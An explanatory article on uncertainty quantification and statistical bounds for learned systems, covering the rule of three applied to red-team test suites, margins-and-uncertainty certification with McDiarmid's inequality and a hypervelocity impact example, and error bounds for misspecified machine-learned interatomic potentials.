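# Uncertainty quantification and physics-style bounds on what learned AI systems do

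## What it means to bound a system that cannot be fully tested

Uncertainty quantification means putting numbers on how far a prediction may be wrong. It has long been routine in physics and engineering, where people must predict how a bridge or a reactor will behave under untested conditions. Researchers now attempt the same for learned systems, which are programs whose behaviour comes from fitting parameters to data rather than from rules a programmer wrote. Neural networks are the main example. Some are small and stand in for a slow physical simulation. Others are large language models, the systems behind chatbots, which have billions of parameters and accept any text as input.

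No one can try every input. A vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10⁸⁰ different twenty-word prompts, roughly the number of atoms in the observable universe. Any claim a developer makes about untested inputs therefore depends on the tests plus either an assumption about where future inputs will come from or some knowledge of how the system works inside, and the claim is only as reliable as that assumption or knowledge.

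### The vocabulary

Engineers fit a learned system's parameters to training inputs. Test inputs are new ones used to measure how well the fit worked, and deployment inputs are whatever users or the world supply afterwards. Theory usually treats the training inputs as random draws from one probability distribution, the training distribution. An input that is very unlikely or impossible under this distribution is out-of-distribution. A distribution shift is a difference between the inputs in training or testing and the inputs in actual use. *Key Concepts in AI Safety* (Rudner and Toner, 2024) gives the example of a self-driving car that learned on the roads of San Francisco and then encounters snow in a Boston winter.

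Suppose a network predicts the drag on an aircraft wing from the wing's shape. A bound is a number that a quantity provably does not exceed (an upper bound) or fall below (a lower bound), given stated assumptions. If someone proved that the network is never more than 4% off for any wing between 10 and 20 metres long, 4% would be an upper bound on its error for those wings. An estimate is a best guess, with no proof of whether it is too high or too low. If an engineer finds an average error of 1% on 500 test wings and expects the same on the next 500, that 1% is an estimate.

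Estimates are often more useful than bounds, because a bound can be vacuous, meaning that it is valid but rules nothing out. For example, "the probability of failure is at most 1" holds for every system. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) bounds the chance that the next output contains a type of failure that testing has not yet found, and shows how easily such a bound becomes vacuous. If the bound is set before seeing any data and without assumptions about the inputs, it can only be 1, because the failures might belong to so many rare types that even a long run of tests would reveal few of them.

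Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise in the data, and more data does not remove it. For example, two wind-tunnel runs on the same wing give slightly different readings because the air is turbulent. Epistemic uncertainty comes from limited knowledge of the right parameters or model. Engineers who have fitted a network to ten wings could reduce it with data from a thousand more. A model is misspecified when no setting of its parameters reproduces the truth exactly, as when a straight line is fitted to data that follow a curve. More data will determine the line's slope more precisely, so a calculation that counts only uncertainty about the slope will give a shrinking uncertainty, while the error from using a straight line remains.

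Coverage is the fraction of cases in which a stated interval contains the true value. In Rudner and Toner's example, a forecaster's ranges for the day's maximum temperature have 95% coverage if 95 of every 100 ranges contain the actual maximum. Proofs of coverage usually assume exchangeability, which means that reordering the past cases and the new one would not change their joint probability.

### Four targets

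A claim that a system is "accurate" or "safe" can refer to several quantities, which people often confuse. Suppose a factory will only ever build 1,000 wings. The network's drag figure is 1% off for 999 of them and 50% off for the last, and the designers count an error above 10% as a failure. Let e(x) be the error on input x, y the true drag, and C(x) the interval the network gives.

| Target | In symbols | Value for the 1,000 wings |
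|---|---|---|
| Worst case over a set of inputs S | largest e(x) for x in S | 50% |
| Average over a distribution P | mean of e(x) when x comes from P | 1.05% |
| Probability of a failure | P(e(x) > 10%) | 0.1% |
| Coverage of an interval | P(y lies in C(x)) | 99.9%, for intervals of 2% either way |

All of these numbers are correct and describe the same network. A bound on the worst case is the strongest kind. It also limits the average and the failure probability, and it requires no probabilities as long as the inputs stay inside S. It is also the hardest to obtain, because a single unusual wing determines the worst case.

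An average error only loosely limits how often large errors occur. By Markov's inequality, the probability of an error of size t or more is at most the average error divided by t. An average of 1.05% thus allows errors of 10% or more in up to 10.5% of cases, about a hundred times as many as occur in the example. The average also barely reflects the worst case when that case is rare. With one bad wing in a million, the average would have been 1.00005%.

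Coverage is easy to raise by widening the intervals, and an interval from zero to infinity always contains the true value. Coverage is also an average over inputs, so intervals with 99.9% coverage can still miss the true value for every wing of some unusual type.

For chatbots, the quantity to bound is usually the probability of a failure. A judge, either a classifier or a person, decides whether an output counts as harmful, and a stricter judge raises the failure rate even if the model hasn't changed. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) uses three nested definitions of failure. The first counts only harmful answers, the second adds any answer that fails to refuse, and the third adds gibberish.

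### No failures in n tests

The simplest bound on a failure probability applies when a developer draws n inputs independently from some distribution, runs the system on each and sees no failure. If the true failure rate is p, the probability of this result is (1 − p)ⁿ. This equals 5% when p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is very nearly 3/n for large n because −ln 0.05 is 2.996. Any higher rate would have produced at least one failure with more than 95% probability, so the developer can state with 95% confidence that the rate is below 3/n.

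*Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) traces bounds of this kind to Clopper and Pearson in 1934 and to Hanley and Lippman-Hand in 1983. Statisticians call the short form the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues recommended it to surgeons who reported operations with no complications, and considered it good for n above 30 (*Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, 1995). Cook gives the example of a proofreader who finds no typos in 20 pages and can conclude only that fewer than 15% of pages have one (*Estimating the chances of something that hasn’t happened yet*, 2010).

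After 3,000 tests without a failure, the failure rate is below about 1 in 1,000. The expected number of failures is the number of queries times the failure rate, so a popular chatbot that answers a million queries a day could still have up to about 1,000 expected failures a day. The true number may be zero. Lowering the upper bound to one failure a day would take three million tests without a failure.

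Existing test suites are smaller than that. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies the rule to red-team suites, which are collections of prompts meant to expose harmful behaviour. If a system passes all 520 prompts of AdvBench, a widely cited suite, its failure rate could still be as high as 0.57%. For 2,100 prompts, the size of the largest suite in Kaur's review, the upper limit is 0.14%. At a million queries a day, these rates would produce about 5,700 and 1,400 failures.

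Kaur does not conclude that such suites are worthless, and they can detect fairly common harms with few prompts. If a harm would occur in 1% of answers, 299 prompts are enough to push the chance of missing it below 5%. For a harm that occurs in 1 in 100,000 answers, the figure is 299,572. The number of prompts needed grows in inverse proportion to the rate, and at some point nobody can run that many. Regulators want catastrophic failures in airliners no more often than about once in a billion hours, and Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) calculate in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* that showing this by testing alone would take around 115,000 years of failure-free running.

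The rule also holds only if the developer fixes n beforehand. A developer who checks the bound after every run and stops once it looks good enough is more likely to end up with a bound that looks good by chance. Li and colleagues designed their method for this situation, and their bound stays valid however often the developer checks it.

### Confidence and probability

The 95% in the rule of three means that, over many uses, the method gives a ceiling at or above the true failure rate at least 95% of the time. This is a frequentist claim, which treats probability as long-run frequency and the failure rate as a fixed unknown number. A Bayesian instead states a probability for the particular system being tested. This requires a prior, which is a probability distribution over the failure rate before the tests. Bayes' theorem then updates the prior with the test results.

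The confidence level of a bound can differ greatly from the probability that the bound holds for the system tested. Suppose 99 of every 100 systems fail on one input in 1,000, and the remaining one never fails. One of these systems, picked at random, passes 3,000 tests. By the rule of three, its failure rate is below 1 in 1,000 with 95% confidence. Yet a faulty system has a 5% chance of passing all 3,000 tests, and faulty systems outnumber perfect ones by 99 to 1, so the probability that this one is faulty is 83%.

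When the data contain no failures, the result depends heavily on the prior. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020), a study of autonomous vehicles, warns that convenient assumptions in the prior can lead to dangerously unsound conclusions. Even priors meant to express ignorance give different limits. After n tests without a failure, a uniform prior gives a 95% upper limit of almost exactly 3/n, while the Jeffreys prior, another standard choice, gives about 1.9/n. Switching from the first to the second would lower a limit of 1,000 possible failures a day to 640. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* recommends that analysts include what they know in the prior and be candid instead of conservative.

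### Only for inputs drawn as the tests were

Everything so far concerns the distribution that supplied the test inputs. Kaur gives a short argument for why it doesn't extend to other distributions, shown here with numbers filled in. Suppose that a system fails on every input in some region A and nowhere else, and that A has a probability of one in a million under the test distribution and 99% in deployment. Then 3,000 tests will find no failures 99.7% of the time, and the rule of three will give a ceiling of 0.1% on the failure rate, but the deployed system will fail on 99% of its inputs. The test results cannot rule this out without an assumption that links the two distributions.

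Kaur measured this gap for language models by comparing prompts from two red-team suites, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 queries from real chatbot users. On a similarity score based on word frequencies, the suites' prompts averaged 0.18 when compared with one another and 0.057 when compared with the real queries. Because those queries came from ordinary use, the comparison doesn't measure how closely the suites resemble what attackers type.

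A failure rate depends on both the system and the distribution of prompts. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) reports OpenAI's figures for hard prompts, which had already provoked misbehaviour in production, and for ordinary ChatGPT traffic. In the hate category, 5.7% of GPT-5.4's answers to the hard prompts counted as unsafe, compared with 39 per 100,000 in ordinary traffic, a rate almost 150 times lower. For extremist content, four successive models had a failure rate of zero on the hard prompts, while the production rate ranged from 0.1 to 4.6 per 100,000. This is consistent with the rule of three, because a few thousand tests without a failure cannot rule out rates that low. But the hard prompts also showed no sign of the roughly eighteenfold increase in the production rate from GPT-5 to GPT-5.1, though that increase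 is based on small counts.

The textbook remedy is to pick tests at random from the operational profile, the frequencies with which real use produces each kind of input. Bloomfield and Rushby call this very demanding even for modest targets such as one failure in 1,000, because the profile, the test environment and the judge all have to be right. Williams and colleagues come close to this kind of sampling by taking real conversations with the previous model and having the new model write the next answer. Their forecasts still depend on next month's users resembling last month's, and they say new applications, world events and seasons would make the forecasts less accurate. When existing test cases are in the wrong proportions, *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) proposes reweighting each class by its modelled probability of occurring, so the difficulty becomes modelling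 those probabilities.

An imperfect judge also loosens the bound. Williams and colleagues searched about 700,000 production answers for new kinds of misbehaviour. The rule of three would have put the upper limit on the rate of any one kind near 0.0004%. They set theirs at about 0.003% because they trusted their audit to notice a new kind only if it occurred at least ten times, and because they allowed for as many as ten new kinds at once.

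The bound also assumes that tests are independent, but prompt writers tend to produce variants of a template, and variants tend to pass or fail together. Kaur uses a correction from survey statistics. If prompts come in clusters of m, with correlation ρ inside each cluster, then n prompts carry about as much information as n/(1 + (m − 1)ρ) independent ones. With clusters of ten and a correlation of 0.1, 3,000 tests are the equivalent of about 1,580 independent ones, and the ceiling rises from 1,000 failures a day to 1,900. Kaur treats this as a first approximation. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) examines the protection software of a nuclear plant and finds that assuming independent, identically distributed tests can make an assessment "extremely optimistic", because software with an unacceptable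 failure rate may still be very likely to get through long testing without a failure.

### What physicists might add

Older engineering avoided these numbers by relying on more than tests. Bloomfield and Rushby explain that after n hours without a failure, and with no other information, the odds of another n failure-free hours are about even. If engineers have studied the design closely enough to be 95% confident that it contains no faults, the same n hours make another 10n likely, so their knowledge of the design replaces nine tenths of the testing. Bloomfield and Rushby think the necessary understanding is currently infeasible for AI, and they would rather surround the learned component with simpler parts that engineers can check.

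Physicists have their own way of using knowledge in place of tests. A bound or estimate is physics-style when it rests on a known mechanism or symmetry, comes with an explicit budget of errors, and has a stated range of validity. For example, Newton's laws give the period of a pendulum's small swing as 2π√(L/g), where L is the length and g the acceleration of gravity. The period does not depend on mass, so nobody has to test other masses. For a one-metre pendulum, the errors add up to about 0.45% at most: 0.05% from a ruler good to a millimetre, up to about 0.15% from using 9.81 m/s² for g anywhere at sea level, and 0.25% from a swing of 11.5 degrees to either side, because the formula ignores the size of the swing. The formula is less accurate for large swings, and at 90 degrees the true period is 18% longer. A clockmaker can therefore predict the period of a pendulum four times as long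 as any yet built, without any assumption about random draws.

Whether neural networks permit anything similar is an open question, and some AI safety researchers have invited physicists to work on it. The AI Safety x Physics Grand Challenge, a research hackathon that Apart Research ran with the research groups PIBBSS and Timaeus on 25–27 July 2025, had "Quantitative Bounds on AI Behavior" as one of its five problem areas. The organisers noted that today's systems offer few provable guarantees, and that misbehaviour may be rare, hard to anticipate or easy to overlook during training. They wanted safety guarantees that still hold once a system's capabilities exceed what current tests can probe. Their suggestions included bounding outputs under distribution shift or adversarial perturbations (input changes chosen to cause an error), quantifying the risk of rare catastrophes, and analysing the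 stability of groups of interacting agents. They also suggested using chaos theory to prove that some behaviour is unpredictable, which would set a limit on how well anyone can forecast a system, but not on what the system does.

Their case for physicists rests more on working habits than on particular theorems. Physicists routinely bound how a system behaves under noise, drift or instability. They know how far a real system is from its theoretical limits, and they are practiced at choosing the level of detail at which a simple description works. *Is AI Physical?*, an essay from a series written with Dmitry Vaintrob, one of the hackathon's speakers, adds the demand for consistency. General relativity, for example, has to reduce to Newton's gravity in flat space, and physicists use such limits to check a new theory against an old one and to decide which theory holds in which regime. According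 to the essay, AI research has too few such limits.

The programme's organisers warn that universality, causality and locality have definite meanings in physics that may not map cleanly onto AI systems, and that "we should be careful of conflating an analogy with universal law." They asked participants to work out when linear or Gaussian approximations of a neural network can be trusted. *Is AI Physical?* acknowledges that theorists overvalue simplicity and tend to treat everything as a Gaussian, the bell curve that makes the mathematics easy but may be a poor fit for messy web data.

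Relying on a rough analogy to physics is riskier for bounds than for estimates. The analogy can suggest a formula that predicts well, and anyone can check the predictions. But a bound is guaranteed only if all its assumptions hold for the system at hand, and a trained network's resemblance to a magnet near its critical temperature does not show that they do.

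## Certifying a physical system from few tests: the hypervelocity impact example

Engineers sometimes have to certify a system they can test only a few times, or not at all. Nuclear weapons are the extreme case. During the moratorium on nuclear tests, the directors of the three US weapons laboratories had to report every year on whether the stockpile was safe and reliable. In 2001 the laboratories began using a framework called quantification of margins and uncertainties (QMU), which the US National Academies' *Use of the QMU Methodology* calls "sound and valuable".

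The framework compares margin with uncertainty for each critical stage of a weapon. The margin is the gap between the performance engineers expect and the minimum required. The uncertainty is how far the true values may lie from the expected ones. The higher the ratio of margin to uncertainty, the more confident the laboratories can be. The W88 warhead, for example, combines a high yield with a low weight, and according to the National Academies this left its primary (the first of its two stages) with a small margin even under the best circumstances. Margins still matter to the yearly assessment. JASON, a group of scientists who advise the US government, considers in its *Plutonium Aging Executive Summary* (2026) when ageing plutonium will reduce a weapon's margin too much.

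A ratio of margin to uncertainty does not by itself bound the probability of failure. Lucas, Owhadi and Ortiz (2008), in *Rigorous Verification, Validation, Uncertainty Quantification and Certification through Concentration-of-Measure Inequalities*, objected that users of the framework often did not define the two terms exactly, and that the ratio often had no clear connection to that probability. They took both the definitions and the connection from a theorem in probability.

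They wanted a theorem because testing is expensive. They calculated that it takes about 3.5 million tests to show, from tests alone and with 99.9% confidence, that a system fails less than 0.1% of the time. They used Hoeffding's inequality, which is very loose when failures are rare. The calculation behind the rule of three needs only about 6,900 tests without a failure for the same confidence, but that is still far too many if each test destroys a rocket.

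### McDiarmid's inequality

The method describes a system by a performance function F, which takes a list of inputs and returns one number, such as the load a beam can carry. The system fails when this number is at or below a threshold. The safety margin M is the mean of F minus the threshold. The diameter of an input is the most that F can change when that input alone moves from anywhere in its range to anywhere else in it, whatever values the other inputs have. Write D₁ to Dₙ for the diameters of n inputs. If the inputs are independent and the mean is above the threshold, McDiarmid's inequality gives

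P(failure) ≤ exp(−2M² / (D₁² + D₂² + … + Dₙ²)).

Lucas and colleagues define the uncertainty, U, as the square root of the sum in the brackets, so the bound depends only on the ratio M/U. To guarantee a failure probability of at most 10%, the ratio must be at least 1.07. The minimum rises to 1.52 for 1%, 1.86 for 0.1%, and 2.63 for one in a million. A ratio of exactly 1 guarantees only that the failure probability is at most 13.5%. These figures apply only when U is a diameter, so they don't carry over to a weapons laboratory that measures uncertainty in some other way.

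The inequality is useful because it adds the squares of the diameters. A hundred inputs with a diameter of 0.05 each could move the output by 5 if they all pushed in the same direction, but U is only 0.5 because independent inputs rarely do so. In the proof, we learn the inputs one at a time and update the expected output after each. The expectation starts at the mean and ends at the actual output. Learning input i shifts it by at most Dᵢ, and the shifts average out to zero. For the output to be M below the mean, the downward shifts must outweigh the upward ones by M, and the probability of this falls exponentially with M².

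The inequality requires the inputs to be independent, so that learning the value of one reveals nothing about the others. If a hundred inputs were copies of one another, learning the first would determine the rest, and the expectation could shift in one step by as much as the sum of all hundred diameters. Versions of the inequality exist for some kinds of dependent inputs, but they require knowing how strong the dependence is.

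The ranges matter because a diameter is a maximum over a range. An input outside its range may have a larger effect, and the bound does not cover it. *Hierarchical multiscale quantification of material uncertainty* (2021), which applies the inequality to materials, stresses that the bound needs no prior on the inputs, so nobody has to know how likely each value within the ranges is.

Unlike the diameters, the mean depends on how likely each input value is. Engineers who don't know the mean can estimate it by running the model on inputs drawn as they will occur in use, but this reduces the margin. By Lucas and colleagues' formula, a hundred runs reduce it by about 0.17U at 95% confidence. If the inputs later come from a different distribution over the same ranges, the diameters stay the same but the mean may change, and a bound that uses the old mean may be false.

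### Models that are not exact

With an exact model of the system, the engineers would need no physical tests. Real models have errors, and Lucas and colleagues treat these as a second performance function, the difference between the real system and the model. This function has its own diameter, which they add to the model's diameter to get the total uncertainty. They also reduce the margin if the model is too optimistic on average. They then need experiments only to find how much the difference can vary. It varies little for a good model, so they hope a few well-chosen experiments will be enough.

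Finding any diameter means searching for the largest possible change. If the search misses it, the diameter will be too small and the bound too low. Checking the slope of F at a typical point is not enough, since F may be far steeper elsewhere. Lucas and colleagues tried two search methods on a simulated ring of 256 beads that crumples as it implodes, with the bending stiffnesses of separate segments as the uncertain inputs. Both methods gave nearly the same diameter, which is reassuring but does not prove that either found the maximum.

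The ring's behaviour was strongly nonlinear, but the margins needed for certification were modest. They shrank as the ring was divided into more segments, because each segment's stiffness then affected a smaller part of the ring. The diameter fell roughly as the number of segments to the power −0.4. The study used a finer simulation with 768 beads instead of experiments, so it tested the mathematics and the search methods but not how well the model matched a physical ring.

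The ring suits the inequality unusually well. *On the application of McDiarmid's inequality to complex systems* (2013) warns that the inequality helps only when a system has many independent inputs with weak individual effects. With one input of diameter D, a simple argument from the mean bounds the failure probability by 1 − M/D, which is lower than McDiarmid's bound for every margin M up to D. When M is half of D, the two bounds are 50% and 61%.

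### A steel ball and a steel plate

*Optimal Uncertainty Quantification* (Owhadi, Sullivan and colleagues, 2010) works through an example in which a gun at a Caltech test range fires steel balls 1.778 mm across at steel plates. The only three inputs are the plate's thickness (1.524 to 2.667 mm), the ball's speed (2.1 to 2.8 km/s) and the angle of impact (0 to 30 degrees from head-on). The output is the area of the hole. The paper takes the gunner's point of view, so a shot fails if it makes no hole.

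The performance function is a formula with seven parameters, fitted to 56 experimental data points. It gives diameters of 8.86 mm² for thickness, 4.17 mm² for angle and 7.20 mm² for speed. The analysis assumes that the three inputs are independent and that the mean hole area lies between 5.5 and 7.5 mm². The threshold is zero, so the margin is at least 5.5 mm². The squared diameters add up to about 148, so McDiarmid's inequality gives an upper bound on the probability of failure of exp(−2 × 5.5² / 148), or 66.4%. The ratio of margin to uncertainty, M/U, is only 0.45.

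That figure is a valid upper bound, but the same information may support a lower one. Optimal uncertainty quantification searches for the lowest. It lists everything the engineers know or assume, then considers every combination of a performance function and an input distribution that fits the list. Each combination has some probability of failure, and the highest of these is the bound. No method can prove a lower one from the same information, because some combinations that fit the list have failure probabilities equal to that value or arbitrarily close to it. Likewise, the lowest of these probabilities is the best lower bound.

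A toy problem shows why the search need not try all of the infinitely many possible distributions. Suppose someone spreads a pound of play-dough along a seesaw between 0 and 1 so that it balances at a point m. How much of the dough can lie at or beyond a point a, to the right of m? Dough beyond a has more leverage than dough at a, so it takes more dough on the left to balance it. Dough on the left has the most leverage at 0, so the least is needed there. The optimum therefore puts a fraction m/a of the dough exactly at a and the rest at 0. With probability in place of dough, this is Markov's inequality, and the worst distribution sits on just two points.

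Owhadi and colleagues proved that much the same happens in general. When the information consists of the inputs' independence and limits on averages, the worst case needs only a few possible values for each input, at most one more than the number of limits that involve it. In the impact example, the only such limit is the range for the mean hole area, so two values per input are enough. A computer can therefore search for the worst case over nine numbers, made up of two thicknesses, two angles, two speeds and a probability for each pair.

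The bounds below are for different sets of information. Every row except the last also assumes independence and the range for the mean.

| Information about the shot | Bound on the probability of no hole |
|---|---|
| Three diameters, with McDiarmid's inequality | 66.4% |
| Three diameters, with the optimal bound | 43.7% |
| Full formula for the hole area | 37.9% |
| Full formula, and a median angle of 15° | 36.5% |
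| Full formula, and a median speed of 2.45 km/s | 30.0% |
| Full formula, and an angle of exactly 30° | 28.0% |
| Full formula, and independent inputs spread evenly over their ranges | 3.8% (the actual value) |

The drop from 66.4% to 43.7% comes from better mathematics applied to the same information, while the later reductions come from adding information. Owhadi and colleagues stress this distinction. The gap between 28.0% and 3.8% comes from the assumptions rather than from slack in the method, since under some distribution that fits those assumptions the system fails 28.0% of the time. They add that anyone who already knew the function and the distribution could easily choose assumptions that give a bound near 4%, and that the hard part is finding narrow assumptions without that knowledge.

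The bounds from 37.9% to 28.0% are also less well established than the 43.7% bound, which comes from a proven formula. Owhadi and colleagues found these smaller bounds with a genetic algorithm, which improves a population of candidate solutions by mixing and mutating them. For the 37.9% bound, the algorithm evaluated the hole formula 15,300 times. They had no proof that it would reach the true maximum, and if it stopped short, the true bound is higher.

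### Reading the worst case

The search finds both a bound and the worst case that produces it. In the worst case for the 37.9% bound, every ball arrives head-on at 2.289 km/s, and 62.1% of the plates are as thin as possible while 37.9% are as thick as possible. At that speed the ball just fails to pierce the thickest plates and makes holes of 8.86 mm² in the thinnest. The mean hole area is therefore 62.1% of 8.86, or 5.5 mm², the lowest mean the assumptions allow. The worst case has head-on shots, even though slanting shots pierce a plate less easily, because head-on shots make bigger holes in the thin plates. Fewer successes are then enough to keep the mean at 5.5 mm², so more shots can fail.

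The engineers can use this to decide what to measure next. Narrowing the range of thicknesses would probably improve the bound, but lowering the maximum angle would not, since the worst case doesn't involve slanting shots. To choose experiments, Owhadi and colleagues compute how high the bound could still be after the least helpful result of each candidate measurement, and pick the measurement for which this is lowest. Among the means and variances of the three inputs, the best first choice was the variance of the thickness, followed by its mean.

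The engineers certify the system if the upper bound is below the tolerable failure rate, and reject it if the lower bound is above that rate. Otherwise they have to collect more information or admit that they cannot decide. With a tolerance of 10%, the gunner could reach a decision only in the last row of the table.

Without the assumption about the mean hole area, the bound would be 100%, even if we knew the formula and the input ranges perfectly. Every plate could have the maximum thickness and every ball the minimum speed, and no ball would get through. The 37.9% bound holds only while the mean hole area in use stays within the assumed range. Owhadi and colleagues also warn that all their bounds hold only if reality is among the possibilities considered, which fails if, for instance, someone applies a physical law outside its range of validity.

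Later studies went beyond the formula to cover other materials and physical shots. *Rigorous model-based uncertainty quantification with application to terminal ballistics, part I* examines how tight the bounds are for steel balls fired at aluminium plates. *Uncertainty Quantification of Material Properties in Ballistic Impact of Magnesium Alloys* (2022) presents both McDiarmid's inequality and the optimal version for magnesium.

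### The same calculation for a classifier

McDiarmid's inequality holds whether or not F describes a physical object. Suppose a classifier gives the correct answer a score between 0 and 1, the score averages 0.9, and a score of 0.1 or less counts as a failure, so the margin is 0.8. If the score depends on a hundred independent inputs and none of them can change it by more than 0.05, the squared diameters add up to at most 0.25. The mean and the diameters are then enough to show that the probability of failure is at most exp(−1.28/0.25), or about 0.6%.

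Now suppose the classifier reads 100 tokens, the words and pieces of words into which a language model divides its text, and each token can change the score by 1. The squared diameters add up to 100, so the bound is exp(−0.0128), or about 99%, which is practically useless. The mean alone gives a much better bound. The score falls short of 1 by 0.1 on average, so by Markov's inequality it falls short by 0.9 or more in at most 11% of cases. Treating the whole text as one input of diameter 1 also improves the bound, to 28%, and doesn't require the tokens to be independent.

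Language models resemble this second classifier. A diameter is the largest effect that a token can have in any context. Most words in a prompt could change without much consequence, but position 40 has a diameter close to 1 if putting "not" there reverses the answer in even one context. With equal diameters and a margin of 0.8, a bound of 1% would require every diameter to be below about 0.053 for 100 tokens, or 0.0053 for 10,000. The tokens in a sentence are also far from independent, since grammar and subject matter tie them together.

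The first classifier has more in common with a surrogate network that replaces a physical simulation, provided that the surrogate's inputs are quantities like the stiffnesses of separately made parts. These can vary independently within the manufacturer's specified ranges, and each may have a small effect on the result, as in the imploding ring. The engineers would still have to find the network's diameters, either by a search, which may miss the maximum, or by a calculation from its weights, which can give a guaranteed upper limit. For a claim about the physical system, they would also have to add the diameter of the network's error, which requires experiments or runs of the original simulation. McDiarmid's inequality would help little for a surrogate with three influential inputs, like the one for the steel ball, though the optimal search could still be worthwhile.

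The inequality applies only partly to image classifiers, because neighbouring pixels in a photograph are usually similar and so are not independent inputs. The electronic noise that a camera adds to each pixel may be close to independent, and it has a narrow range. The inequality could therefore bound how often noise causes a classifier to mislabel one particular photograph. Each new photograph would need its own mean and diameters.

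In *Data-Driven Certification of Neural Networks with Random Input Noise*, Anderson and Sojoudi (2021) pursue this kind of guarantee for neural networks, using sampled data instead of diameters. Their method gives a lower bound on the probability that a network's outputs are safe when its inputs carry random noise, which may have any distribution. They observe that most certification methods instead assume an adversary or the worst possible input.

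The steel-ball formula is a learned system in a minimal sense, because its seven parameters were fitted to data. But physicists chose its form, including a speed below which the ball makes no hole, and three inputs describe the whole situation. No one appears to have published an attempt to certify a language model from its margin and diameters, and the 99% in the example above suggests why.

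## Worst-case error bounds for machine-learned models of atoms

The steel-ball formula has seven fitted parameters, but the functions materials scientists fit to predict how atoms move have hundreds or thousands. To simulate a melting crystal or a spreading crack, a computer moves every atom in steps of about a femtosecond (10⁻¹⁵ seconds). Simulating one nanosecond takes about a million steps, and each step requires calculating the force on every atom. Accurate forces usually come from density functional theory (DFT), an approximate quantum-mechanical calculation of how electrons arrange themselves around the nuclei. DFT is far too slow to repeat a million times for a large piece of material.

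A machine-learned interatomic potential is a fitted function that replaces DFT calculations. It takes the positions of the atoms and returns their energy, and the forces follow from how the energy changes as the atoms move. Many potentials describe each atom's surroundings, out to some cutoff distance, by a list of numbers called features. Designers choose features that stay the same when the whole crystal rotates, because rotation doesn't change the crystal's energy. The energy of an atom is a weighted sum of its features, and the total energy is the sum over atoms. The weights are the parameters, fitted by least squares to DFT energies and forces for thousands of small groups of atoms.

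### Errors without noise

DFT data contain almost no aleatoric uncertainty, since repeating a calculation gives the same answer apart from tiny rounding differences. *Uncertainty Quantification for Misspecified Machine Learned Interatomic Potentials* (Perez, Subramanyam and colleagues, 2025) argues that most of a potential's error therefore comes from misspecification when training data are plentiful. No choice of a thousand or so weights can match 100,000 energies and forces exactly. Developers accept this error because a larger potential slows every simulation step.

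DFT has errors of its own. Physicists must choose among many approximations for one of its terms, and Simmons, Swinburne and colleagues (2026) point out in *Physics Informed Priors for Machine Learning Interatomic Potentials with Uncertainty Quantification* that each choice gives different forces for the same atoms. An error bound based on DFT data limits how much a model's predictions can differ from DFT results, but they may differ more from the behavior of a real crystal.

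Bayesian regression, the usual way to put uncertainties on fitted parameters, fails here for a reason that a one-parameter problem shows. Suppose the truth is y = x², and someone fits the line y = ax to exact values of y at N inputs spread evenly between 0 and 1. For large N, least squares gives a = 0.75. Bayesian regression also needs a noise level, and a standard deviation of 0.01 seems generous for exact data. The posterior for a then has a standard deviation of 0.01 × √(3/N), which is 0.0017 for 100 points and 0.00017 for 10,000. But at x = 1 the line predicts 0.75, and the true value is 1. The line meets the curve only at x = 0 and x = 0.75, so the range of predictions from a narrow posterior around a = 0.75 excludes the true value at almost every x, and more data make that range narrower.

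One could instead treat the misfit as noise. The typical distance between line and curve is 0.11, so a band of 0.22 on either side of the line contains the curve for every x up to about 0.97. This works for single predictions, but materials scientists mostly want quantities that combine many predictions. For example, the energy needed to create a defect is the difference between the energies of two nearly identical crystals. The potential makes similar errors on both, which largely cancel. Swinburne and Perez (2024) note in *Parameter uncertainties for imperfect surrogate models in the low-noise regime* that separate error bars on the two energies would greatly overstate the error in the difference. A distribution over the parameters avoids this, because each set of parameters predicts both energies, and therefore their difference.

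### Why the posterior collapses

Swinburne and Perez trace the collapse to the quantity that Bayesian regression minimises. Suppose each value of a predicts a narrow bell curve of outputs centred on ax. A distribution over a then predicts the average of these curves, weighted by the distribution. Its penalty is minus the logarithm of the probability density that this average gives to the true output, averaged over inputs. The penalty can be negative because a density can exceed 1.

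This penalty is hard to minimise directly. Bayesian regression instead computes a separate penalty for each value of *a* and minimises their average, with a correction for the prior that fades as data accumulate. (PAC-Bayes bounds, which limit the average loss on new data, lead to the same posterior.) By Jensen's inequality, the average of the separate penalties is never below the true penalty, so it is an upper bound. But the average is lowest when all the weight is on the single best value, so spreading the weight over several values never lowers it, even when no single value fits all the data.

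In the example, a distribution concentrated at a = 0.75 has a true penalty of about 59 when the bell curves have a standard deviation of 0.01, and about 6,200 when the standard deviation is 0.001. A distribution spread evenly over values of a from 0 to 1 has a penalty close to −1 in both cases. Its penalty is this low because, for every x between 0 and 1, it includes a value of a that gives exactly the right answer, a = x.

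### Covering every training point

To turn this observation into a requirement, Swinburne and Perez define a pointwise optimal parameter set for each training point. The set contains every choice of parameters that reproduces that point exactly. In the example, the set for the point at x = 0.8 contains only a = 0.8. With a thousand parameters, each set is large, because matching one number leaves 999 parameters free. When the model is misspecified, no choice of parameters belongs to all the sets.

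If a parameter distribution has no mass in or very near some point's set, every bell curve in the average misses that point, and its penalty grows like one over the noise squared as the noise shrinks towards zero. A sound distribution must therefore have some mass in every set. The Bayesian posterior does not meet this condition, and a distribution that meets it cannot collapse to a single value, however much data arrives.

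Many distributions obey the rule, including uselessly wide ones, so Swinburne and Perez look for a compact one. From each point's set they take the member that fits the rest of the data best. For a model linear in its features, this has an exact formula:

θᵢ = θ* + (rᵢ/hᵢ) A fᵢ, where hᵢ = fᵢᵀ A fᵢ.

Here θ* is the ordinary least-squares fit, rᵢ is its error on point i, fᵢ is the point's list of features, and A is the inverse of the average of f fᵀ over the training data. The leverage hᵢ measures how unusual the point's features are. In the example, f is x and A is 3, so the leverage is 3x². The error of the best line is x² − 0.75x, and the formula gives a = 0.75 + (x − 0.75) = x, as it should.

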